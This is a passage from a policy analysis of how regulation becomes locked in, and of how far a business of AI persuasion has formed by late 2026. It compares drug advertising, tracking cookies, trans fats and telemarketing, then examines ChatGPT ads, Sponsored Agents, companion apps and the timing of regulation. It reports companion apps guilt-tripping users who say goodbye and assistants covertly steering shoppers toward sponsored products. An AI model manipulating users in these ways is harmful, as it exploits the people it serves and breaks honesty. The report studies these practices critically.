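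Culpepper and Thelen call this advantage "platform power". They argue that politicians fear angering people who rely on a service every day, so a popular platform benefits even when it does not lobby. They expect the alliance between users and the platform to break when an issue sets users' interests against the company's or makes people think as citizens instead of consumers. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from internet companies, European lawmakers strengthened the privacy law they were drafting. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, California passed a privacy law in about a week, although its legislators were also trying to head off a stricter ballot measure.

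The evidence that users protect companies from regulation is weak. Culpepper and Thelen describe their article as mainly conceptual and say that platform power is too recent to test systematically. Uber's victory lasted three years, until the city council froze most new ride-hailing licenses in 2018. Napster, a music-sharing service, had tens of millions of users when courts shut it down. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers rights in California*, an interview with Thelen, mentions Google's campaign to turn Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. Parliament passed the law anyway in 2021, with some concessions. Uber won its 2020 California ballot measure on drivers' rights, but it and its allies spent over $200 million, so the spending may explain the result as well as user loyalty does.

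Firms also gain legal protection over time. Each court decision that protects advertising as speech can narrow what a later law may do, as happened with tobacco. American agencies that reverse a long-standing policy must consider how far firms have relied on it. A rule is therefore easier to defend in court if it is adopted before firms have come to rely on being unregulated.

The last obstacle is a technical standard that others have built on. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is worth more to a railway if connecting railways use it too, so no company wants to change alone. But when many change together, the switch can be quick. In 1886, after months of preparation, railways in the American South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days to match their northern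 neighbors.

### Prescription drug advertising

The United States and the European Union made opposite choices about advertising prescription drugs to the public. American rules used to make television commercials for these drugs impractical by requiring a long summary of the drug's risks. Since 1969, the rules had also allowed a commercial to state only the major risks if the company made "adequate provision" for viewers to get the rest. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made this option usable in 1997 by issuing guidance that companies could refer viewers to a website, a telephone number, a print advertisement or a doctor.

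Drug advertising to the public was already growing before the FDA's guidance, though from a very small base. Spending rose from $13.1 million in 1989 to over $900 million in 1997, according to *Characterization of medication advertisements in a popular US parenting magazine*. *Promotion of Prescription Drugs to Consumers and Providers, 2001–2010* reports that spending reached $5.9 billion in 2006, then fell by a quarter to $4.4 billion in 2010. EMARKETER's *Pharma marketers spent more than $10 billion on prescription drug ads* puts the 2024 total at $10.1 billion, about half of it for television. After inflation, that is only about 10% above the 2006 peak, though the two totals come from different data. Most of the growth therefore happened within ten years of the guidance.

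Europe banned advertising prescription drugs to the public before it was much of a business anywhere. The European Community prohibited it on television in 1989, and *Council Directive 92/28/EEC* (1992) extended the ban to other media. The ban has survived repeated attempts to loosen it. In 2002 the European Parliament rejected a plan to relax it. In 2008 the European Commission proposed letting companies give the public "information" about prescription drugs. According to an official European Parliament summary, advertising would remain illegal, but Prescrire's *Direct-to-consumer advertising (DTCA) disguised as patient "information" [2007-2012]* (2014), from an independent French drug bulletin that campaigned against it, describes the proposal as advertising under another name. National governments did not examine the amended version from 2012 onward.

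Canada's experience shows how an exception can weaken a ban. Advertising prescription drugs to the public is illegal there, but in 2000 the government began allowing "reminder" advertisements that name a drug without saying what it treats. *Twelve Years' Experience with Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs in Canada* (Mintzes, Morgan and Wright, 2009) reports that spending on advertising drugs to the public rose from under C$2 million a year before 1999 to over C$22 million in 2006. Spending per person in the United States still averaged 24 times the Canadian level.

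The American government has been trying to reverse course since September 9, 2025, when President Trump ordered a crackdown on misleading drug advertising. Regulators sent more than 100 warning and cease-and-desist letters and announced that they would abolish the "adequate provision" alternative. The prospect of a new rule evidently did not persuade companies to cut back. Spending on national television drug advertisements rose by 16% in 2025, to $5.96 billion, according to EMARKETER's *Pharma prescription drug TV advertising spend reached nearly $6 billion in 2025*. EMARKETER also reported that companies spent nearly $1.1 billion in the first two months of 2026.

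The FDA planned to publish its proposed rule in December 2026 and then take public comments for two or three months. Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026) reports that the administration denies the change amounts to a ban, but drug regulation lawyers doubt that a commercial could list every risk at an affordable length. The campaign group Public Citizen thinks even this rule would not do enough. In July 2026 it asked the FDA for an outright ban on advertising prescription drugs to consumers (Worst Pills, Best Pills, *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*). Senators Bernie Sanders and Angus King have introduced a bill that would impose such a ban.

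Media companies, as well as drug companies, have money at stake. Drug advertising is the largest advertising category on American radio, according to *FDA Prepares An 'Economically Significant' Change for Radio* (Coats, 2026). The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for news publishers, also warns in *FDA Announces Proposed Rule on Direct-to-Consumer Advertising* that the rule could amount to a ban in practice. In 1997 almost no broadcaster depended on income from drug advertising.

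Opponents also have legal arguments. Zywicki (2026), in *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, argues that the rule would violate the constitutional protection of commercial speech, which the Supreme Court established in a case about pharmacists advertising drug prices. An earlier rule, issued by the first Trump administration in 2019, required companies to state drug prices in television commercials. The courts struck it down because Congress had not given the health department that power.

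This comparison supports the lock-in argument, since Europe and the United States have each kept roughly the policy they had when the business was small. But other differences between them could also explain this. European governments pay for most prescription drugs, so they have a financial reason to discourage demand, and they face no equivalent of the constitutional protection that American courts give advertising. New Zealand complicates that explanation because it also funds drugs publicly and has no such protection, yet it allows drug advertising.

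American lawmakers may also have held back because the evidence was mixed. *Advertising (Human Medicines)*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, notes that American studies disagree about the effects of drug advertising. In a 2005 experiment, Richard Kravitz and colleagues sent actors to doctors with made-up symptoms. Of the actors who described major depression, 31% received an antidepressant when they did not ask for one, and 53% did when they named a brand they had seen advertised. Of those who described a milder reaction to stress, which often needs no drug, the shares were 10% and 55%. Asking for the brand made doctors more likely to treat depression, but also more likely to prescribe a drug that may not have been needed.

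### Three attempts to undo tracking

Online profiling relied largely on third-party cookies, small files that a browser stores for a company other than the site the person is visiting. The 1997 internet standard for cookies recommended that browsers refuse third-party cookies by default. Advertising networks objected, and the two main browser makers, Netscape and Microsoft, kept accepting these cookies. Changing the default setting would have caused little disruption then.

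Google announced in January 2020 that its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. It postponed the change in 2021, 2022 and 2024, then abandoned it in July 2024 and planned to ask users to choose instead. In April 2025 it dropped that plan too. That October it retired most of the replacement technologies it had spent about six years developing.

Apple's browser, Safari, blocked all third-party cookies in March 2020. Apple and Google faced the same technical standard and the same evidence about privacy, but Apple earns most of its money from devices and Google from advertising. This suggests that the standard was not the main obstacle to blocking them in Chrome. Chrome's larger share of users also mattered, because publishers could tolerate losing cookies in Safari more easily than in the browser most of their readers used.

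Google's income is only part of the explanation. Rival advertising companies complained that removing cookies would hurt them more than Google, which knows a great deal about its users without cookies. Britain's competition regulator investigated, and in 2022 Google made a legally binding commitment not to remove cookies until the regulator's concerns were resolved. This commitment, meant to protect competition, slowed a change that would have improved users' privacy.

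Estimates of how much publishers would lose without cookies differed widely. In a 2019 Google experiment, turning off cookies for some users cut the advertising revenue that 500 large publishers earned from those users by 52% on average. Economists Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied one large media company and found that an advertisement earned only about 4% more when the user had a cookie. Google's figure probably overstates the loss from a complete ban, because advertisers in the experiment could move their money to users who still had cookies. Nobody could have measured either effect before the business existed, so delaying regulation did produce knowledge, but it didn't settle how much publishers would lose.

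The EU tried to change tracking through its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect on May 25, 2018. That day, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems's group complained that Facebook was forcing users to accept personalized advertising. Meta first argued that its contract with users permitted the practice, and then that it had a legitimate business interest. European authorities and courts rejected both arguments in 2023. In November 2023 Meta introduced "pay or consent", which let users either accept tracking or pay from €9.99 a month for a version without advertisements.

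The European Commission decided that this did not give people a real choice and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025, under a newer law on the largest platforms. The fine was about half a day's revenue. In December 2025 Meta agreed to let European users choose advertising based on less of their data, starting in January 2026. By then more than seven years had passed since the complaint, and the law it cited had been in force throughout. Europe supplies nearly a quarter of Meta's revenue, so each month of delay was worth far more than the fine. The case is good evidence that a profitable firm can delay the effect of a late rule. It is less clear that the size of the business made the rule harder to pass, since European lawmakers did pass it.

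Apple restricted tracking on its phones with one software update, which the EU could not do in years. Since April 2021, apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refuse. Before the change, Facebook ran full-page newspaper ads arguing that it would hurt small businesses. In February 2022, Meta estimated that the prompt would cost it about $10 billion that year, or roughly 8% of what it would otherwise have earned.

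Meta's revenue fell by about 1% in 2022 and grew by 16% in 2023, as it rebuilt its systems to target advertisements with less data. The $10 billion was the company's own estimate, made when it had reason to blame Apple. Competition from TikTok and a weak advertising market also reduced its revenue. Small advertisers still had losses. Guy Aridor and colleagues found that people clicked about 37% less often on Meta advertisements that had relied on data from other websites.

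Meta's dependence on tracking did not protect it, because Apple controlled the phones and did not bear the cost. Apple may even have benefited, since it sells its own ads. In 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it designed the prompt. The episode suggests that a firm may overstate how much it would lose from a proposed rule, and that a business can survive a restriction its managers describe as disastrous. It also shows the limits of such restrictions, because personalized advertising continued.

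### Practices that governments ended

Food companies began using partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fats, in 1911. The oils were cheap, kept food fresh longer and were used in thousands of products. In 1990 a Dutch experiment found that trans fats raised harmful cholesterol and lowered the protective kind. Denmark restricted them in 2003. The United States required companies to list them on labels from 2006, and in 2015 gave manufacturers three years to remove the oils from most foods.

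The FDA estimates that the average American's trans fat intake fell by 78% between 2003 and 2012, before any government ban. Many manufacturers changed their recipes rather than print a high trans fat figure on the label. The FDA put the cost of removing the oils at about $6 billion over 20 years and the benefits at about $140 billion. Nearly three decades passed between the Dutch experiment and the American deadline, but most of that delay came before the first rule. Even after a century of use, the oils were not hard to replace, because companies could sell nearly the same cookie made with a different fat.

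Secret steering may not have such a good substitute. An assistant that openly recommends sponsored products would earn less if customers discounted its advice. However, the small effect of labels in the book experiment suggests that customers might not discount it much.

Telemarketing is a clearer case of an industry losing quickly. In 2003 the FTC created a national list of people who did not want sales calls, and people had registered over 50 million numbers before it took effect that October. The industry warned that up to two million people could lose their jobs. A week before the list was due to start, a federal judge ruled that the FTC lacked authority to run it. Congress authorized it within two days, by 412 votes to 8 in the House and 95 to 0 in the Senate. Another judge then ruled that the list violated free speech, but an appeals court upheld it in February 2004. In a survey that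 winter, 92% of people who had signed up reported getting fewer calls.

Telemarketing calls were a nuisance that needed no experiment to prove. Millions of people had the same complaint and could register it in a minute, which overcame the usual difficulty of organizing a large, scattered group. Customers who don't notice that an AI assistant is steering them have no such complaint. The Do Not Call list also exempted political campaigns, charities and opinion surveys, so the politicians who voted for it could keep making their own campaign calls. Later, cheap internet calling let swindlers ignore the list, and Americans now receive billions of automated calls a year. The rule ended a legal business but could not stop callers overseas who were willing to break the law.

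### Critics of lock-in, and rules that lock in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with bad technologies. In 1990 they examined the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived even though August Dvorak's rival layout was much faster. They found that the best evidence for Dvorak's layout came from US Navy tests that Dvorak may have helped to run. In a 1956 government test, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than typists who spent the time practicing on QWERTY.

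In 1995 they separated three situations that people call path dependence:

- History determines which option wins, but the others would have been no better.
- The winning option turns out to be worse, but nobody could have known that when choosing it, and switching now would cost more than it is worth.
- The winning option is worse, people could have known this, and a better choice was feasible.

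They think only the last is a failure that a government could have corrected, and they found few convincing examples. If a switch would bring more benefit than cost, somebody can usually profit by organizing it. For example, the owner of a better technology can lend it out or sell it cheaply until enough people use it.

This criticism weakens stories about keyboards more than it weakens the power problem. Collingridge's dilemma is about their second situation, in which a choice looks reasonable at the time and becomes too expensive to reverse, and they accept that this happens. Their point about profit also assumes that the people who would gain from a switch know it and can pay for it. A customer who does not know that a shop's assistant is steering them will not pay extra for one that doesn't. Still, their work gives us reason not to assume that a practice is harmful because it is entrenched,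 or that any rule made before entrenchment would have been an improvement.

Rules can also become entrenched. Many American states forbid car manufacturers to sell directly to the public, which protects independent dealers. Barry and Pollman report that these laws have lasted more than fifty years despite repeated attempts by large manufacturers to weaken them, though Tesla has won exceptions in several states. The dealers who benefit are organized in every state, and a car buyer may not know the rule exists. The EU's cookie consent rules are a milder example. Since 2009 they have required most websites to ask permission, which led to pop-up banners that many people click away without reading. The EU was still discussing how to fix the rules in late 2025.

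The survival of the European ban on drug advertising does not show whether the ban works well or keeps useful information from patients. Lock-in therefore does not automatically favor acting early, since it makes mistakes more harmful whether regulators act too early or too late. The argument for an early rule is stronger when the rule will not create a group whose income depends on keeping it.

### Does size cause weak regulation?

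When a large industry has weak rules, lobbying may be the reason. But the industry may have grown because customers like the product, and regulators may have left it alone because the evidence of harm was weak. Weak regulation can also come first and cause the industry to grow, as it did with American drug advertising, which became large after the FDA relaxed its guidance.

The famous cases of late regulation are a biased sample, as the early ones were. Suppose that governments tried to end 100 established practices, and that 30 were hard to end and 70 were easy. If writers remember 20 of the hard cases and seven of the easy ones, about three-quarters of the remembered cases will be hard, although most of the 100 were easy. There are many books about tobacco, for example, but few people study the 2003 telemarketing list. The cases in this section have the same weakness because they are all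 well known.

The most useful comparisons are between cases where the evidence of harm is the same but the amount of money that depends on the practice differs. Safari and Chrome come closest to this. The American and European drug rules are a weaker comparison because so much else differs between the two systems. In the table, "strong" means that several cases in different industries support the mechanism and its main rival explanations look unlikely. "Moderate" means that the cases fit but have other plausible explanations, and "weak" means that the evidence is sparse or contradictory.

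| Obstacle to a late rule | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and sunk investment | Chrome kept cookies that Safari blocked; Meta delayed compliance in the EU for years | Meta's revenue recovered within two years of Apple's prompt; food companies replaced trans fats | Moderate |
| Concentrated interests that lobby | Congress stopped the FTC's children's advertising rule; car dealers kept their protection | Congress overrode the telemarketers in two days | Strong for delay, moderate for permanent defeat |
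| Users who defend the service | Uber's 2015 campaign in New York | The 2018 license freeze; Napster; Australia's news law | Weak |
| Legal rights that accrue | Courts limited what American states could do about tobacco advertising | Courts upheld the telemarketing list | Moderate in the United States, weak elsewhere |
| Technical standards | Publishers and advertising firms depended on cookies in Chrome | Safari; the 1886 change of railway gauge | Weak on its own |

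The grade for lobbying is highest because the pattern recurs in otherwise dissimilar industries, and because the records show what the lobbyists asked for and what Congress then did. Those records are more direct evidence than a comparison of outcomes. But the FTC's proposal on children's advertising had real defects, and Congress might have rejected it even without the lobbying campaign.

For persuasive shopping assistants, technical standards and sunk investment should contribute least to lock-in, because the assistant's instructions are easy to change. Users may defend a free assistant, but they have little reason to defend its steering. Income and lobbying are the most likely sources of lock-in, and both depend on how much money companies already earn from AI persuasion.

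## How far has a business of AI persuasion already formed?

By December 2026, ads in ChatGPT were bringing in about $2 billion a year, roughly 4% of OpenAI's revenue. These ads are labeled boxes that appear with an answer, so they work more like search ads than like the assistant in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. Companies have also begun to sell AI agents that talk customers through a purchase, but OpenAI started testing its own version only in September.

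### ChatGPT's advertising

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described advertising as a last resort. In January 2026 the company announced that it would try advertising. Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, attributed the change to financial pressure, since OpenAI had burned through about $8 billion in cash the year before.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9 with American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and the ads they had responded to before. It kept ads away from users it believed to be under 18 and from conversations about health or politics. Free users could turn the ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

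Within six weeks, OpenAI's ad business had passed $100 million in annualized revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year), according to Babu's (2026) *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*. Fewer than a fifth of users were then seeing an ad on any given day. On August 31, OpenAI announced that the rate had reached $1 billion. In early December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it had reached $2 billion less than a month earlier, and $3 billion on Cyber Monday, the biggest online shopping day of the year. Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* quotes her warning not to read too much into a single day.

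| Date | Advertising, annualized | OpenAI's total revenue, annualized | Advertising's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $0.1 billion | Over $20 billion | Under 0.5% |
| August 2026 | $1 billion | Over $40 billion | Under 2.5% |
| November 2026 | $2 billion | About $50 billion | 4% |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | $3 billion | About $50 billion | 6% |
| 2030 (company targets) | $100 billion | Over $280 billion | Up to 36% |

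Many news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion in September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this figure counted the full price of sales made through partners, to allow comparison with Anthropic. With that total, the November share would be just under 3%.

Annualized figures also make a fast-growing business look larger than it has been. If the rate rose steadily between the announced figures and stayed a little above $2 billion in December, ChatGPT's ads would earn roughly $0.9 billion in 2026. That is about 2.5% of the $35 billion OpenAI has projected for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

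The 2030 share combines two forecasts. Axios reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, and Fortune (2026) reported the forecast for total revenue. Two other forecasts give good reason to doubt the advertising target. The advertising group WPP Media expects generative AI ads worldwide to be worth $100 billion in 2030, so OpenAI would need the entire market to meet its target. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) forecasts only $5.41 billion of spending on chatbot ads in the United States that year.

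Even an unrealistic target can contribute to lock-in, because a company will lobby to protect income it has promised investors as well as income it already has. OpenAI has a further reason to protect its ads, because advertising was one of the few parts of its business known to be growing fast while total revenue hardly changed in October and November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections.

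Advertisers do not yet depend on ChatGPT. The price of a thousand ad views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks (Stan 2026, *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*). In August some agencies complained publicly that the ads were not producing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*. But by November Amazon was buying them, while blocking OpenAI's software from collecting its web pages (Scanlon 2026, *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers*).

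### What outcome-based bidding rewards

Advertisers first paid for ChatGPT ads by the view. They can now also pay by the click or use outcome-based bidding, where the system optimizes for a result such as a sale or the advertiser pays for that result. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns use one of these two newer methods. It does not give separate figures for each, so outcome-based bidding alone could still be a small share.

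To optimize for sales, the system has to learn who bought something. Advertisers put tracking code on their websites or send OpenAI their purchase records. The system can then predict which people, in which conversations, are likely to buy. OpenAI has not published its formula, but advertising platforms usually rank ads by something like this:

income per 1,000 views = 1,000 × chance of a click × chance that a clicker buys × payment per sale

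Suppose two advertisers each pay $50 per sale and 1% of viewers click on either ad. If 2% of the clickers buy from the first advertiser, its ad earns the platform $10 per thousand views. If 5% buy from the second, that ad earns $25, and the system will show it more often. The formula doesn't include why the second ad sells more. The product may be better, the ad may exaggerate, or the system may have learned to show it to people who are anxious or in a hurry.

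OpenAI states that it always labels ads and that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Both statements can be true while the advertising system learns to persuade, because neither covers which ad a person sees, when it appears or how it is worded. OpenAI is also introducing a tool that adapts an ad's wording to the conversation, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026).

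However, payment by results doesn't always reward persuasion. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that when eBay stopped buying search ads for its own name, nearly all the lost clicks came back through the free results, because those customers were going to eBay anyway. A system paid per sale can likewise do well by finding people who have already decided to buy. Outcome-based bidding may also spare users some irrelevant ads. No public evidence shows that ChatGPT's ad system has learned to exploit anyone, but nobody outside OpenAI has the data to check. OpenAI reports that its measures of user trust have held steady, but that doesn't rule out steering that users don't notice.

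### AI that makes ads and AI that talks to customers

Most companies that use AI in advertising use it to write copy, make images or choose audiences. This lowers the cost of producing ads and lets a company test many versions. But each ad is still a fixed message that a journalist or regulator can save and examine. An AI agent that talks with the customer can answer objections and supply new arguments, and every conversation is different. This second use resembles the experiments in which AI out-argued people.

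OpenAI's August announcement mentioned plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT's users. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which clicking an ad starts a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the business. According to the Korean report, only some American advertisers are taking part, and OpenAI labels the conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

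This is more honest than the hidden steering in the book experiment because the user knows whose agent is talking, as with a salesperson in a shop. But unlike a labeled box, a Sponsored Agent can raise the chance that a clicker buys, which is part of the formula above. If OpenAI or the advertiser adjusts these agents to increase sales, techniques that work will spread whether or not anyone has judged them fair. OpenAI has not announced that it makes such adjustments.

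The advertising technology firm Smartly already runs a similar format on Meta's platforms, where clicking an ad opens a chat with a shopping agent. Smartly told reporters that these ads produce five times as many sales as Meta's basic ads, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*. Smartly sells the product, so its claim is weak evidence about persuasion, but it shows what sellers are telling their clients.

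Outside advertising, companies such as Sierra rent out AI agents that handle customer service and sales. Sierra already charges for results, which can include persuading a customer to buy something extra or not to cancel a subscription. It passed $100 million in annualized revenue in November 2025, but it is much smaller than ChatGPT's ad business.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta had large advertising businesses before they had chatbots. Google announced in October 2024 that it would put ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results (Privacy International, *From chatbots to adbots*, 2024). Microsoft had already put ads in its chatbot. Olson wrote in January 2026 that Google was preparing ads for its Gemini chatbot, though a Google executive had denied any such plan a month earlier.

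Google sells more than $80 billion of ads a quarter, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. In late October 2026 its shares fell more than 12% in a day, which the technology writer John Battelle attributed to investors seeing people move from ordinary search to AI answers. Google has more reason than OpenAI to oppose government restrictions on ads in AI answers, because OpenAI would lose a new source of income while Google would lose a replacement for income it already depends on.

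Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, uses AI conversations mainly to choose ads. Since December 16, 2025, what people say to its AI assistant has helped determine which ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in the EU, Britain and South Korea. Meta excludes subjects such as religion, health and political views, but users who talk to the assistant cannot opt out. The assistant does not need to try to sell anything, since someone who asks it about hiking may later see ads for boots. This extends the profiling that regulators have struggled to change for 25 years.

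### Companies that refuse advertising

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. It advertised the decision during the Super Bowl with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", and OpenAI's Sam Altman called the campaign dishonest, according to WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort*. *The Era of Ad-Supported AI* (2026) reports that the search company Perplexity sold ads but phased them out, citing users' trust.

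These choices show that an AI company can earn money without ads, which weakens any claim that a restriction would make chatbots impossible to fund. But they are weak evidence that a company with a billion mostly non-paying users could manage without ads, since Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Such promises can also change. Altman's position that ads were a "last resort" lasted less than two years, and Google, Facebook and Instagram all began without ads. Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it changed its mind.

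### Companion apps

Companion apps earn most of their money from subscriptions and in-app purchases. Appfigures, which tracks app stores, expected them to take in about $120 million in 2025. A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing power behind every extra message, so it gains nothing directly from long conversations, but it gains a great deal if an attached user never cancels. Ads or charges per message would make the conversations themselves profitable.

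The Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied what popular companion apps do when a user says goodbye. In about two-fifths of 1,200 farewells, the app replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, these replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. They also annoyed people and made some more likely to say they would quit. Companies that want to keep their users therefore have some reason to avoid them. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had designed the replies or the models had picked them up from training data.

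Companion apps may also become harder to change because users defend them. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users reacted as though they had lost a partner. Within weeks the company restored the feature for existing customers. But Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, after parents sued, and the company survived. The industry's revenue is small enough that lost income is a minor obstacle to a rule. The distress that a sudden change would cause some users is a more serious obstacle, and that distress grows with each year people spend with the same companion.

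### Political campaigns

In politics, too, AI that makes ads is more common than AI that talks to voters. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published a fabricated video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer saying words that an online news outlet had quoted from an interview with him. Viewers could criticize the ad because everyone saw the same one. Conversational campaigning is newer. In late 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller named Ashley to talk with voters about her policies. She lost the primary, which is little evidence of whether the calls worked. CBS News reported that by 2026 campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages.

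No large industry depends on AI agents that canvass voters, and most campaigns close after the election, so they have no lasting investment to protect. But the firms that supply campaigns stay in business, and politicians write the rules for tools that help them win. Politicians exempted their own calls from the do-not-call list for telemarketers. A rule on AI agents in politics might therefore be hard to pass even while very little money depends on the agents.

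### Lobbying and election spending

AI companies already spend heavily on politics. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its main donors. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Meta set up its own groups to support friendly candidates for state office. The industry is divided, however, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favors AI safeguards.

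Most of this money concerns AI regulation in general, and there is little sign that chatbot advertising was a main reason for it. But the same lobbyists could oppose a rule on persuasion at little extra cost. They have not always won. Much of the industry wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

### What is still easy to change

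| Practice | Position in December 2026 | Difficulty of changing it | Sign of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored Agents in ChatGPT | Limited test | Low | Any advertiser can use them and pay by the sale |
| Labeled ads in ChatGPT | About 4% of revenue | Low to moderate | Ads pay for most of the cost of free use |
| Ads in Google's AI answers | Part of a business worth over $320 billion a year | High | Already present |
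| Meta's use of AI chats to choose ads | Routine in most countries | High | Already present |
| Companion apps | Little revenue, attached users | Low for companies, higher for users | Income starts to depend on time spent |
| AI agents that canvass voters | Experiments | Low in money, higher in politics | Both parties rely on the same suppliers |

These ratings are judgments based partly on earlier cases. Meta estimated that Apple's tracking prompt cost it about 8% of its revenue, but its revenue recovered within two years. Losing 4% would probably not do OpenAI lasting harm, particularly as it could still sell subscriptions, which some users might buy instead. Google is different because a rule on search ads could affect its main source of profit.

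OpenAI now lets businesses run ChatGPT ads from HubSpot, which stores customer records, and Shopify, which hosts online shops. In October 2026, Meta, Sierra and many other companies agreed on a standard for AI agents in online shopping, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. If such standards have no place to record who paid for a recommendation, adding one later will mean changing every system that uses them.

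OpenAI's public argument for ads is another sign to watch. The company already says ads help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. If users come to believe that a rule on advertising would take away their free chatbot, they may defend the ads as Uber's customers defended Uber.

Regulators can see only some of these signs. OpenAI is not yet a public company that has to report its finances, so it chooses when to announce its advertising revenue. It has not published how much of that revenue comes from outcome-based bidding or from Sponsored Agents, the two figures that would best show whether its income depends on persuasion.

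## How can a regulator decide before the evidence is in?

Regulators considering a rule on AI persuasion don't know how often it harms people, whether anyone would notice the harm, or how hard companies would fight a ban in a few years. Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, mostly about forests and pollution. Their methods help show which of the missing facts matter most, but cannot supply them.

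### Option value

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let a company log a forest. The timber is worth 130. The standing forest is worth either 60 or 180 with equal probability, or 120 on average, so logging looks better on a simple comparison.

But suppose botanists can find out the forest's true value within a year, and the delay costs 10. If the forest turns out to be worth 180, the government keeps it. If it turns out to be worth 60, the government sells the timber for 130. The average result is 155, or 145 after the cost of the delay, which is 15 more than the government would get by logging immediately. That 15 is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

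The idea that keeping options open has value goes back to two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher thought governments could still make irreversible decisions, but should count the lost flexibility against them. If waiting would teach the government nothing, keeping the option open has no value.

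Letting AI persuasion spread could be hard to reverse, like logging a forest, since companies might come to depend on the income. That would be a reason to restrict it now and reconsider later. But the restriction might also be hard to undo. Pindyck (1998) points out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that lasting damage is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, while unrecoverable compliance costs, such as the price of a filter fitted to a power station, are a reason to wait.

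Pindyck's model shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose the harm from a pollutant fluctuates by about 20% a year with no overall trend, the government discounts the future at 4% a year, and none of the rule's cost can be recovered. The government should then wait until the harm is twice the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the rule. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Sims considers political inflexibility along with unrecoverable costs, and reports that together they often outweigh irreversible environmental damage.

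The best time to act also depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a government that doesn't know whether the harm from pollution is rising or falling over time. Random fluctuations in the harm make it better to wait, but if the unknown trend could be steep in either direction, the government should on average act sooner.

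A rule on AI persuasion would probably have low unrecoverable costs, because an assistant's instructions are easy to change, but repealing it could still be politically difficult. There is little evidence on how much these considerations matter in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. For AI persuasion, too, a better estimate of the harm might be more useful than a more sophisticated theory of when to regulate.

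### The precautionary principle

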